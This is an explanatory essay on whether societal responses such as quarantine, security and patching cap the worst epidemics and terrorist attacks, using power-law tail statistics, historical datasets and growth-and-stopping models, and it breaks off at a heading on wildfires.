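# Does society's response limit the damage of the worst attacks and epidemics?

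## What it would mean for response to limit the worst outcomes

Most epidemics, terrorist attacks and outbreaks of malicious software harm few people or machines, and a small number do nearly all the damage. Researchers therefore worry most about the largest events, including ones far worse than any on record. One view is that societies limit the worst events by reacting to them. People stay at home, governments close borders and pay for vaccines, engineers patch computers, and police hunt for attackers. An adaptive response is any action that people or institutions take because of an event or threat and that changes its course. Whether such responses limit the worst outcomes is a question about disease, terrorism and computer worms, and more recently about attacks carried out partly by AI systems.

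Intuitively, larger disasters provoke larger responses, but some move too fast for any response to stop them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) makes both points, arguing that people may cooperate to reduce a great harm once they recognise it, so a process that does global damage must either impede their response or have too much momentum for anyone to stop. Much therefore depends on how much damage has been done by the time people can first react. Some events are already large at that point. Others start small and grow, either in a few huge jumps or in a long cascade of moderate steps, and the cascade gives responders the most chances to interrupt it.

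Both intuitions fit some events, but neither gives the odds of a very large one. To estimate those odds, it helps to describe precisely how often events of each size occur.

### Measuring the tail

A damage distribution describes how often events of each size occur, with size measured in deaths, infections, machines or money. The exceedance probability is the chance that an event is larger than a given size. For many quantities, this probability falls very quickly as size increases. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf’s law* gives the example of human height, where the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The probability falls more slowly for city populations, and the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

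Quantities of this second sort often have a power-law tail, in which the exceedance probability falls in proportion to size raised to the power minus alpha. If m is the size at which the power law begins, then

chance of an event larger than x = (m / x)^alpha.

Alpha is the tail exponent. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, so large events are less rare. The power law in the table starts at 10,000 deaths, and the table shows how many of every 1,000 events exceed each size for two values of alpha.

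| Deaths exceed | Alpha = 0.71 | Alpha = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 195 | 32 |
| 1 million | 38 | 1 |
| 10 million | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.28 | 0.00003 |

Each row is ten times larger than the one above, so readers can check the columns by multiplying repeatedly by 10^−0.71 (about 0.195) or 10^−1.5 (about 0.032). *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimated the value 0.71 from epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It measured deaths per year as a share of world population, not total deaths, so the table uses its exponent only as an illustration.

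Tails can be even heavier. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Epidemics are 98% Below Average* describes an imaginary disease with an exponent of 0.25, a figure taken from measles and whooping cough on the Faroe Islands. Half of all years have 16 infections or fewer, a quarter have 256 or more, and an eighth have 4,096 or more. The probability halves each time the size increases sixteenfold.

Many authors, including Newman, report the exponent of the probability density, which is alpha plus 1, so his figure of 1.80 for the intensity of wars is an alpha of 0.80. The data may also not follow a power law. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, explains that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, can look almost exactly like a power law over several orders of magnitude and yet has a finite mean. Corral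 (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the historical epidemic data and found them compatible with a power law but also with distributions whose tails are not heavy in this sense.

### Four things a response can do

"Response limits the damage" can mean four different things, and they have different consequences for the far end of the distribution.

Response can make events much rarer without changing the shape of the tail. If better hygiene or policing prevents half of all outbreaks or plots, whatever size they would have reached, every number in the table halves. Marani and colleagues assumed a fixed distribution of epidemic intensity and let the number of epidemics per year vary as the record shows. On that basis, they estimated that the average wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918–1920 influenza was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years today.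 They don't credit response for the difference, but a response that stopped outbreaks from starting would also reduce the number of epidemics per year.

Response can also shrink every event by the same factor. Suppose it cuts each death toll to one part in k of what it would have been. An event now exceeds x deaths only if it would have exceeded k times x without the response, and the chance of that is

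(m / kx)^alpha = (m / x)^alpha ÷ k^alpha.

If response divides every death toll by k, the probability of exceeding any given toll falls by a factor of k^alpha. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which unconstrained spread of COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. With k = 8 and alpha = 0.71, the factor is 8^0.71, or about 4.4. Events above one million deaths drop from 38 per thousand to 8.7, and events above 100 million from 1.4 to 0.33. The factor is the same at every size, and alpha does not change.

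Marani and colleagues' full model also accounts for how many epidemics began in each recent year. In that model, an epidemic with the death rate that COVID-19 actually reached recurs on average every 59 years, and one eight times as intense every 209 years. The ratio is about 3.5, somewhat below the 4.4 of the pure power law. Under both estimates, an eightfold cut in deaths reduces the frequency of catastrophes of a given size by much less than eightfold. Under the power law, preventing 77% of events outright would reduce that frequency just as much.

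A third possibility is that response works better the larger an event gets, which would raise alpha and make the tail steeper. Raising alpha from 0.71 to 1.2 would make events above one million deaths about 9 times rarer and events above 100 million about 90 times rarer. The hope that big disasters provoke big responses rests on this effect, which requires the proportional effect of the response to keep growing with the size of the event.

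Finally, response can impose a cut-off, a size that events essentially never exceed. If no epidemic could kill more than 100 million people, the bottom row of the table would go to zero and the rows well above it would hardly change.

The first three effects are forms of thinning, in which large events become rarer or smaller but no size is ruled out. The cut-off is truncation, in which the exceedance probability above some size falls much faster than the power law or drops to zero. Evidence that response saves many lives supports thinning, but dismissing the most extreme scenarios requires a separate argument for truncation, or at least for a much steeper tail.

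### Why the position of the cut-off matters so much

In the left-hand column of the table, each tenfold increase in size makes events about 5.1 times rarer but ten times deadlier. Each band of sizes therefore adds nearly twice as much to the expected damage as the band below it, and the total keeps growing until something limits the size of events. With alpha at 1.5, each tenfold increase makes events 32 times rarer, so the contributions shrink and the largest events hardly affect the total. When alpha is 1 or less, a power law with no upper limit has an infinite mean. Newman explains that the average of any real sample is still finite, but it is not a reliable guide to the next sample, because sooner or later an enormous event raises it.

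No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, gives the formula for a power law that stops abruptly at a size c:

mean = [alpha × m / (1 − alpha)] × [(c / m)^(1 − alpha) − 1] / [1 − (m / c)^alpha].

With m at 10,000 deaths and alpha at 0.71, a cut-off at 8 billion deaths gives an average of about 1.24 million deaths per event. Lowering the cut-off to 80 million, 1% of the world's population, reduces the average to about 308,000. With alpha at 1.5, the same change in the cut-off changes the average by about 1%. For heavy tails, then, the expected damage depends mostly on the upper limit. The forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* reports a similar pattern in data on actual epidemics, with 94% of expected annual epidemic deaths, as a share of world population, coming from cases in which at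 least 0.1% of people die.

If the eightfold shrinkage held for every event, including one that would otherwise have killed everybody, the maximum death toll would fall to an eighth of humanity and the mean would fall eightfold. If the tail became thinner but still extended to the whole population, the mean would fall by a factor of only about 4.4. The dispute is over how response affects the very largest events, which nobody has observed.

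The historical record may not show where the cut-off is. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years. They distinguish the real tail, which must end at the size of the world's population, from the apparent tail, which seems to have no limit because no observed event comes near the real one. They used a mathematical transformation to build in the limit. Corral objected that this transformation is arbitrary. To show how much the choice matters, he kept their tail exponent of 0.62 and changed only the way the tail ends. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, his simulations gave a mean of 26.5 million deaths with Cirillo and Taleb's method, 18.3 million with an abrupt stop at 8 billion, and 2.7 million with a gradual decline on a scale of 80 million.

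The data are not enough to tell which of these is right. Nearly all of Corral's alternatives agree up to about one billion deaths, and a set of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one larger than that. So the historical record would probably contain no billion-death epidemic even if nothing limited their size. Corral does expect a limit well below the full population, but he bases this on the physics of spreading processes, which tend not to fill the whole space open to them. That limit would exist even if society did not respond to epidemics.

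The lack of observations at the extremes seems to be the main obstacle to arguing from history that they are self-limiting. The case for a cut-off has to come from the mechanisms that would produce it. The alternative is to extend the fitted curve beyond the observations, which gives alarming results. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues optimistically assumed that a vaccine or treatment for a new disease would begin to reach people after one year. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur on average more than once every 12,000 years. An epidemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme in their record, to kill half of humanity in a year. If there is a cut-off anywhere between those two intensities, the 12,000-year estimate is meaningless.

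### Speed, delay and capacity

A few more quantities describe how an event gets large and what a response has to change.

For infectious disease, R0 is the average number of people one case infects at the start, when everyone is susceptible. Rt is the same average at a later time, after immunity and changes in behaviour have altered it. The epidemic grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A response can save lives by lowering Rt, or by treating patients better and so lowering the infection fatality rate, which is the share of infected people who die.

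The growth rate, g, is the exponential rate at which damage from a virus or a computer worm grows while nothing stops it, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. The stopping rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that response halts the growth. At a constant h of 0.05 per day, growth lasts 20 days on average, though some events run much longer. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) showed that exponential growth with a constant chance of stopping is enough to produce a power-law tail. Because growth is exponential, modest differences in its speed or duration lead to very different outcomes. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that the growth rates of pandemics can be thin-tailed while their death tolls have no finite mean.

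Response delay is the time from the start of an event to the moment the response takes effect. If damage doubles every three days, two extra weeks of delay multiply it by about 25. Saturation is the point at which damage exceeds what responders can handle, as when hospitals run out of beds. Past that point, response weakens as damage grows, which makes a steeper tail less likely. If response cuts ordinary epidemics eightfold but collapses in the largest ones, the upper rows of the table improve, the bottom row stays the same, and the tail becomes flatter.

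### Response during an event and response between events

Some responses happen while the damage is under way, as when people avoid contact, health officials trace cases, or administrators disconnect infected machines. These responses can in turn affect the event that caused them. In the COVID-19 model of *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution*, for instance, people respond more strongly the further their estimated risk of infection rises above a level they accept. An extreme event could limit itself through such responses, but only if they work within the time that its growth rate allows.

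Other responses come between events. After an attack, airports change their screening; after an epidemic, governments build laboratories and stockpile masks; after a computer worm, companies install the patch they had put off. This hardening, or learning lessons, can make later events rarer, slow their growth or shorten the delay before someone reacts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention, which people must do in advance, from response, which limits a catastrophe once it has begun, although they note that advance work can strengthen response too.

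Between-event response means that epidemics in 1700 and 2020 met different defences, so fitting a single curve to both mixes different conditions. Marani and colleagues tried to avoid part of this problem by leaving out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and they used no data from after 1945. Their exponent therefore describes a world without most of modern medicine, which may make it too pessimistic for natural disease today. Between-event response is also limited because people learn from past events, which are mostly small. An event bad enough to threaten everyone would probably have some unprecedented feature, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, and past lessons may not cover it.

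## What the record of past epidemics and attacks shows

If something capped the size of disasters, the historical record might contain fewer very large events than a power law predicts. On a graph with logarithmic axes showing the probability that an event exceeds a given size, a power law is a straight line, and a cap would bend the far end downward. Some statisticians who looked for this bend in lists of past epidemics and terrorist attacks found one, but it depends on a few dozen events, and causes other than society's response could produce it.

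### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics runs from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19 and leaves out any that killed fewer than 1,000 people. Half of the listed epidemics killed 76,000 people or fewer, but the average death toll is 4.9 million. Four epidemics account for about 80% of the deaths: the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS.

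Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. They report a tail parameter of 1.62, the inverse of the tail exponent alpha, so alpha is about 0.62. The standard error is large, at 0.52. Alpha ranges from 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error, and within two it can exceed 1, where the mean would be finite even without an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite. Because old death tolls are unreliable, they also randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times, and the estimate implied an infinite mean each time. Randomly removing up to seven epidemics made little difference. These checks address errors in individual tolls, but not the uncertainty from having only 25 large epidemics.

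Cirillo and Taleb then set the upper limit at the world's population of 7.7 billion and calculated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. The mean for the epidemics on the list was 13.9 million. They call the higher figure the shadow mean because it can't be seen directly in the data. It is about 6 million higher because it extends the fitted curve past the Black Death's toll to the entire world population.

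Any cut-off on the size of past epidemics must have been at least as high as the largest epidemic on the list. By the list's estimates, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people out of a world population of about 392 million, or 35%, and the Plague of Justinian killed about 29%. No epidemic since the Black Death comes close, and the 1918 influenza killed about 2.5%. This gap is weak evidence that responses have improved, because only 19 epidemics on the list have killed more than 200,000 people since 1485. With alpha at 0.62, each of them had about a 1.7% chance of killing as many people as the Black Death, so there was about a 72% chance that none of the 19 would do so even if nothing had changed.

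### A different curve fits as well

Corral's 2020 reanalysis of the same list showed that the shape of the tail is hard to determine from the data. A lognormal curve fitted all 72 epidemics, while a power law gave an acceptable fit only above about 33,000 deaths. For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal was no significant improvement on the power law. Corral then generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from his lognormal curve and ran the same tests on them. The largest artificial epidemics also appeared to follow a power law, although they came from a lognormal. The graphs that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as evidence of a heavy tail looked the same for the artificial lists as for the real one.

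Corral also found that the estimate of alpha rises as he leaves out more of the smaller epidemics. It is 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and 0.45 above about 360,000, and it passes 1 when only the very largest remain. The tail would steepen this way if response worked better against larger epidemics, but a lognormal distribution produces the same drift without any response, and so would gaps in the record. If chroniclers left out many small epidemics, the lower part of the curve would be too flat and the upper part would look steep by comparison. The record does have gaps. Between 735 and 1485 the list contains only the Black Death, while after 2000 it contains about one epidemic every two years. In a single history of Spain, Corral found ten epidemics missing from the list that had each killed more than 10,000 people.

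Even a lognormal tail would not be reassuring. The 18 epidemics on the list that killed more than a million people killed about 21 million each on average. Corral's lognormal curve, which has no upper limit, gives an average of about 109 million for epidemics above the same threshold.

Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple model in which each case infects a random number of others, epidemics stay small if R0 is below 1. If R0 is above 1, they either die out early by luck or grow without limit. If R0 is exactly 1, their sizes follow a power law with an alpha of 0.5. Corral supposes that societies react when an epidemic gets large and that their measures push Rt down to about 1. Such responses would produce a tail even heavier than Cirillo and Taleb's. He calls this account highly idealized, but it means that a heavy tail in the historical record doesn't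 prove that societies failed to respond.

### The assumed upper end

Corral's 2024 paper included several ways of ending the power law besides the three described earlier, again with alpha at 0.62 and for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people.

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Gradual decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
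| Gradual decline on a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Abrupt stop at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Everything beyond 8 billion moved to exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |

The average for the epidemics on the list is 14.0 million, in the middle of this range. (The 26.5 million differs from Cirillo and Taleb's own 20.1 million because Corral used a pure power law starting at 200,000 deaths, not their fitted curve.)

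The last row shows where the high values come from. A power law with no upper limit gives some probability to epidemics that kill more people than exist. Corral moved that probability to a death toll of exactly 8 billion. As a result, about one epidemic in 700 kills everybody, and these epidemics alone add about 11 million deaths to the mean. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation has nearly the same effect, because its probability density grows without limit as the death toll approaches the whole population. Corral considers this unphysical, since there is no reason to expect epidemics to cluster at human extinction.

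His preferred alternative is a test that could in principle locate the cut-off. Researchers would plot the distribution of epidemic deaths for regions of different sizes, see how the bend in the curve shifts as the region grows, and extrapolate to the whole planet. The test requires the location of each death, which no historical list records.

### Epidemics without modern medicine

Marani and colleagues avoided the problem of the upper limit by studying yearly intensity, which has no fixed maximum, instead of total deaths. Their record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 is larger than Cirillo and Taleb's. They have death tolls for 182 epidemics, know that 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and have only the dates for the other 105. They fitted their curve to epidemics that killed more than one person per million per year, which would be about 8,000 people a year today. The curve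 follows the data over almost four orders of magnitude, with alpha at 0.71 at the upper end and no visible cut-off. Changing each intensity at random by up to 50% made little difference.

Because Marani and colleagues left out the epidemics that medicine had ended, their data cannot show whether medicine makes the worst epidemics rarer or caps their size. When they apply the curve to the present, they assume medicine has no effect on intensity, so their 400-year interval for an epidemic like that of 1918 is not evidence that modern medicine fails against the worst epidemics.

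The exclusion also leaves some response in the data. Between 1600 and 1945, people fled from plague, ports quarantined ships, and American cities closed schools and theatres during the 1918 influenza. The 0.71 already includes any effect these measures had, so Marani and colleagues' claim that their selection rules leave disease dynamics unaffected by "treatments or interventions" seems too strong. Using intensity also makes response look more effective in one respect, because a measure that spreads the same deaths over twice as many years halves the intensity without saving anyone.

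Marani and colleagues' calculation for COVID-19 has similar problems. They give an average interval of 59 years for the death rate that COVID-19 reached (about 3.55 million deaths in 72 weeks) and 209 years for a death rate eight times as high. The gap between these intervals is an unreliable measure of how much the response reduced the pandemic's severity. The factor of eight is the top of a range from modelling of "some countries", but they applied it to the whole world. A factor of two or three would give an interval somewhere between 59 and 209 years. Unconstrained spread is also an unlikely alternative, because many people would have avoided infection without any government order. Finally, people also responded to the historical epidemics on the curve with quarantines and avoidance. The fair comparison would be COVID-19 with those responses but without vaccines and modern treatment,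 and nobody has a good estimate of how many people would have died in that case.

### Terrorist attacks

There is far more data on terrorism than on epidemics. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*) used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to the middle of 2006, of which 10,878 killed or injured at least one person. They found that deaths per attack follow a power law above 12 deaths, with a density exponent of 2.38 (an alpha of 1.38). Attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are therefore about 24 times rarer. This tail is much thinner than the tail for epidemics, and the mean number of deaths would be finite even without an upper limit.

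Clauset and colleagues also compared the OECD, a group of 30 mostly rich countries, with the rest of the world, this time counting the injured together with the dead. The density exponents were 2.02 in the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere, so alpha was 1.02 and 1.51. A tenfold increase in casualties makes an attack about 10 times rarer in the OECD and 32 times rarer in other countries. Rich countries have better hospitals and police, so if response capacity steepened the tail, the OECD should have the higher alpha. Clauset and colleagues suggest that industrial societies may make larger attacks possible, or that terrorists aim their largest attacks at them for political reasons. They favour the political explanation, because eight of the thirty countries account for 84% of the OECD attacks. The comparison is also a little uneven, since the power law starts at 13 casualties in one group and at 47 in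 the other.

Attack data through 2006 show no sign that better security between attacks had made the largest ones rarer. Attacks large enough to fall in the tail of the size distribution occurred every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006. Given the large variation around both averages, the frequency was roughly unchanged, although smaller attacks became more common. The two periods are hard to compare, however, because the size at which the tail begins rose over time and the database started to cover domestic attacks more fully in 1998. A growing number of attempts could also have hidden an improvement in security. Most attacks in this tail killed tens of people, so their stable frequency is weak evidence about attacks that kill thousands.

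### How unusual was 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, concluded that the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was not an outlier. It killed 2,749 people, while the next largest attack in their data, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. They removed the New York attack from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, drew thousands of random samples from the rest, and fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample. They then calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more. The chance was between 11% and 35%, depending on the curve.

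The journal printed the paper with several comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) repeated the analysis with a generalized Pareto distribution, which Cirillo and Taleb, and also Marani and colleagues, used for epidemics. This distribution can have a power-law tail, a thin tail or a fixed upper limit. The answer depended on the minimum attack size they included. The stretched exponential in the table falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

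| Curve | Smallest attack included | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (Clauset and Woodard) | chosen for each sample | 35% |
| Power law (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 deaths | 30% |
| Stretched exponential (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 deaths | 19% |
| Lognormal (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 deaths | 11% |
| Generalized Pareto (Reich and Porter) | 10 deaths | 9% |
| Generalized Pareto (Reich and Porter) | 50 deaths | 1% |
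| Generalized Pareto (Reich and Porter) | 100 deaths | near 0% |

The bottom row is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a cut-off. Using only attacks with more than 100 deaths, Reich and Porter estimated a slightly negative shape parameter, which, taken literally, implies a maximum of around 3,300 deaths. But they had only 33 attacks of that size, and the confidence interval includes curves without any limit. Like Clauset and Woodard, they also left out 9/11, the largest attack. They suggest that a different process may govern extreme attacks, much as tropical storms and ordinary thunderstorms are different processes that both produce rain. If so, the cut-off applies only to ordinary terrorism and does not limit the size of extreme attacks.

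Mohler (2013), in another of the comments, found a similar bend among attacks with explosives, where the 40 to 50 largest fell below the fitted power law. When he fitted a separate, steeper power law above 80 deaths, the chance of an explosive attack the size of 9/11 dropped from 37% to about 4%. He attributed the poor fit to how Clauset and Woodard chose where the tail begins. They minimized the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, but both curves are close to 1 at the far end, so even a bad fit to the largest attacks makes only a small gap. He also noted that their power law gives about a 1% chance that the largest attack on such a list kills more than 37,000 people, and he questioned whether knives or firearms could do that. If they cannot, the limits of the weapons would bend the curve even if society did not respond.

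The margins of error may also be unreliable. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 64% and 71% of the time. Gill (2013) doubted that a single distribution could describe four decades of attacks, since terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe while new conflicts produced attacks elsewhere.

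Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another 9/11-sized attack between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19% to 46% if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and at 4% to 12% if there were 400 a year. No single attack of that size followed, but the absence of one doesn't help to choose between the curves, because every forecast had made it the more likely outcome.

The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Under Clauset and Woodard's power law, attacks at least that deadly are about three times as common as attacks the size of 9/11. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they would occur about every five years, so 7 October was not surprising on that curve. But this result depends on counting 7 October as one attack. The database that Clauset and colleagues used counts each target in each place on each day as a separate event, and it lists 9/11 as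 three attacks. By the same rule, 7 October would count as many attacks on towns, military bases and a music festival, none of them close to 1,200 deaths.

No published study of the terrorism tail seems to include 7 October yet, and newer work on related data does little to settle whether a cut-off exists. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reported that deaths per attack between 2002 and 2014 followed a power law even within individual cities. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fitted only power laws to deaths per event in those two wars, so its fits could not have revealed a cut-off. It took the curve from a model in which groups of fighters merge and break up.

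### Events that are missing from every record

All of these disputes exist because there have been so few extreme events. Another century of data would add a few large epidemics and perhaps a few attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. But the conditions that produce such events would change over that time, so the new ones might not fit the curve drawn from past events.

Records also leave out disasters that somebody prevented. Gill points out that terrorism databases consist mostly of attacks that took place, because plotters cancel some plans and governments do not always report the plots they stop. An attack that would have killed 5,000 people may therefore not appear if police prevent it. Clauset and Woodard accept that their probabilities assume prevention will continue much as in the past. Health authorities contained the SARS outbreak of 2003 after it had killed between 774 and 916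 people, too few for Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics. The data used to judge whether response limits epidemics thus omit one of the best-known successes of quarantine.

The worst possible events are also missing from the record because of what philosophers call observer selection. An epidemic that killed everybody would leave nobody to record it, so no historical record can include one, however likely it was. Suppose the risk of such an epidemic had been 10% in every century. Humanity would have had about a 12% chance of surviving twenty centuries, and if it did survive, its historians would find no extinction in their records, just as they would if the risk had been one in a million. Whether survival is still some evidence of a low risk is disputed. Evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as how often disease wipes out other species, avoids this problem.

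Observer selection matters much less for events that fall short of extinction. Survivors of an epidemic that killed half of humanity would have written about it, so the absence of one from the record is evidence that such epidemics are rare, though weak evidence because there have been few large epidemics. But extinction events, which no historical record could include, can account for much of the expected harm. In the last row of Corral's table, the one epidemic in 700 that kills everybody contributes more than a third of the average death toll.

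## How the timing of response shapes the tail

Historical records contain too few extreme events to show whether society's response caps their size, but a model can at least show what kind of response would. In the simplest model, damage grows exponentially until something halts it, and the final size depends on how soon that happens.

### A constant chance of stopping

Suppose damage starts at D0 and grows at rate g, reaching D0 × e^(gt) after t days. If the stopping rate, h, is the same every day, the chance that growth lasts more than t days is e^(−ht).

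An event exceeds size x only if its growth lasts long enough to get there, which takes ln(x / D0) ÷ g days, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting that time into e^(−ht) gives

chance of an event larger than x = (D0 / x)^(h/g).

This is a power law that starts at D0, and its tail exponent, alpha, is h/g. Longer events are exponentially rarer but also exponentially larger, and the ratio of these two rates sets alpha. Reed and Hughes used the result to explain the sizes of cities, incomes and internet files. A year later, they applied it to gene families in *Power-law distributions from exponential processes*.

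For example, if h is 0.1 per day, growth stops after ten days on average. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Alpha | Chance of growing more than 1,000-fold | Chance of growing more than a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 60 days | 0.87 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 0.43 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 days | 15 days | 0.22 | 22% | 5% |

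Halving the doubling time halves alpha, so each chance in the table is the square root of the one above it. Doubling h to 0.2 per day would offset this by doubling alpha. At a doubling time of three days, it would bring the chance of thousandfold growth back down from 5% to 0.25%. If an event grows twice as fast, responders must therefore act twice as fast to keep the same odds.

In this model, half of events grow less than fivefold when damage doubles every three days. But alpha is below 1 in every row, so mean damage would be infinite if nothing else limited it. Alpha rises above 1 only if the average delay is shorter than 1.44 doubling times, or about 4.3 days when damage doubles every three days.

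Growth can also stop without a response, as when an outbreak dies out by luck or attackers lose interest. If response adds h to the rate at which such causes already stop events, alpha rises by h/g. A response with an average delay of ten days adds 0.87 to alpha when damage doubles every six days, but only 0.22 when it doubles every day and a half. In both cases the response thins the tail but does not cap the damage. With a constant stopping rate of 0.1 per day and a three-day doubling time, an event that has already grown a million-fold has a 37% chance of growing another tenfold, the same as one that has just begun.

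Reed and Hughes's calculation also produces a power law if nothing stops the growing process and researchers observe it at a random moment. A list that includes some events still under way, as Cirillo and Taleb's does with COVID-19, could therefore show a power law for reasons unrelated to response.

Real growth is irregular, but Reed and Hughes showed that the power law survives if growth fluctuates at random around an average. Their formula implies that fluctuations pull alpha towards 1. If expected damage doubles every three days and daily growth varies with a standard deviation of about 30%, alpha is 0.48 instead of the 0.43 that steady growth gives. They also considered a population in which births and deaths balance, like an epidemic with Rt at 1. The number still active when the process stops then has a stretched exponential tail, which falls faster than any power law. Corral's balanced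 epidemics had a heavy tail because he counted everyone ever infected and assumed that nothing from outside ended the outbreak.

### When the stopping rate depends on damage

The assumption that h is constant is the easiest to doubt, since governments do more about a large epidemic than a small one. Reed and McKelvey examined the same assumption in a 2002 study of forest fires in six regions of North America. Their ratio of the rate at which fires go out to the rate at which they grow corresponds to h/g. A constant ratio leads to a power law, but the fire records did not seem to fit one over their full range.

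If h changes with damage, the formula for alpha still holds locally, so the slope of the tail at any size D is the stopping rate at that size divided by g. The two examples below extend Reed and Hughes's calculation and do not come from their papers. They measure damage in multiples of its starting size.

In one example, response strengthens in proportion to damage, so h = h0 + cD. Adding up the chance of stopping at every size along the way gives

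chance of growing more than x-fold = x^(−h0/g) × e^(−c(x − 1)/g).

The left-hand factor is the old power law. The right-hand factor is close to 1 while x is small, but it falls quickly toward 0 once x passes about g/c, which truncates the tail. At that size, the stopping rate from the extra response alone equals the growth rate.

In the other example, response saturates, so h = h0 / (1 + D/K). The stopping rate has halved by the time damage has grown K-fold, and it keeps falling from there. The same calculation gives

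chance of growing more than x-fold = [(K + x) / (x × (K + 1))]^(h0/g).

As x increases, this chance levels off above zero, at (K + 1)^(−h0/g), the share of events that response never stops. Those events grow until they reach a physical limit, such as the size of the population.

The table compares the cases for a doubling time of three days, with h0 at 0.1 per day and both g/c and K set to 1,000.

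| Growth of more than | Constant h | h rises with damage | h falls with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 100-fold | 14% | 12% | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| 10,000-fold | 1.9% | 0.0001% | 5.2% |
| 1 million-fold | 0.25% | practically zero | 5.0% |

The columns hardly differ until damage has grown a hundredfold, so records of small and medium events would be almost no help in telling which column applies. Yet events that grow a million-fold are 20 times as common when response saturates as when it stays constant. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a global catastrophe must either impede the response or have too much momentum, which correspond here to a falling h and a large g.

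Neither formula can hold at every size. In the rising case, the average delay would be about ten hours once damage had grown 10,000-fold and about six minutes after a million-fold growth, which is less time than most institutions need to hold a meeting. If the average delay can't fall below one day, the stopping rate h can't exceed 1 per day, and the tail becomes a power law again once h reaches that maximum. If damage doubled every three days, alpha would then be 4.3, and each tenfold increase in size would make events about 21,000 times rarer, which is effectively a cut-off. But if damage doubled every hour, alpha would be only 0.06, and 87% of events that reached any given size would go on to grow tenfold, so the tail would have no practical cut-off.

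The falling case is also extreme, since responders may keep some ability to stop an event however large it gets. If h fell only to a minimum above zero, the tail would become flatter but keep declining, and a smaller share of events would go unstopped.

### Responses that depend on time

Some responses improve with time rather than with damage, for example when laboratories learn about a pathogen or engineers analyse a worm. Suppose h starts at 0.1 per day and rises by 0.01 every day. Compared with a constant h of 0.1, this cuts the chance of thousandfold growth from 5% to 0.06% when damage doubles every three days, but only from 22% to 7% when it doubles every day and a half, because the faster event leaves less time to learn. The tail curves downward like the lognormal distribution that Corral fitted to the historical epidemics. It eventually falls faster than any power law, but without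 a cutoff at any particular size.

A guaranteed deadline would do more. If response always stopped growth within T days, no event could grow by a factor of more than e^(gT). With a 60-day deadline, that factor is about 1,000 when damage doubles every six days. Each halving of the doubling time squares the factor, so it is about a million when damage doubles every three days and a trillion when it doubles every day and a half. The year that Marani and colleagues allowed for a vaccine is too long to cap an epidemic's growth this way. Any epidemic that doubled more often than about every 11 days could grow from one infection to 8 billion within the year if nothing else slowed it.

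How reliably responders meet the deadline matters as much as how early it is. If they miss it in one event out of a hundred, only the remaining defences limit the damage in that event.

### Evidence from a model of wildfires

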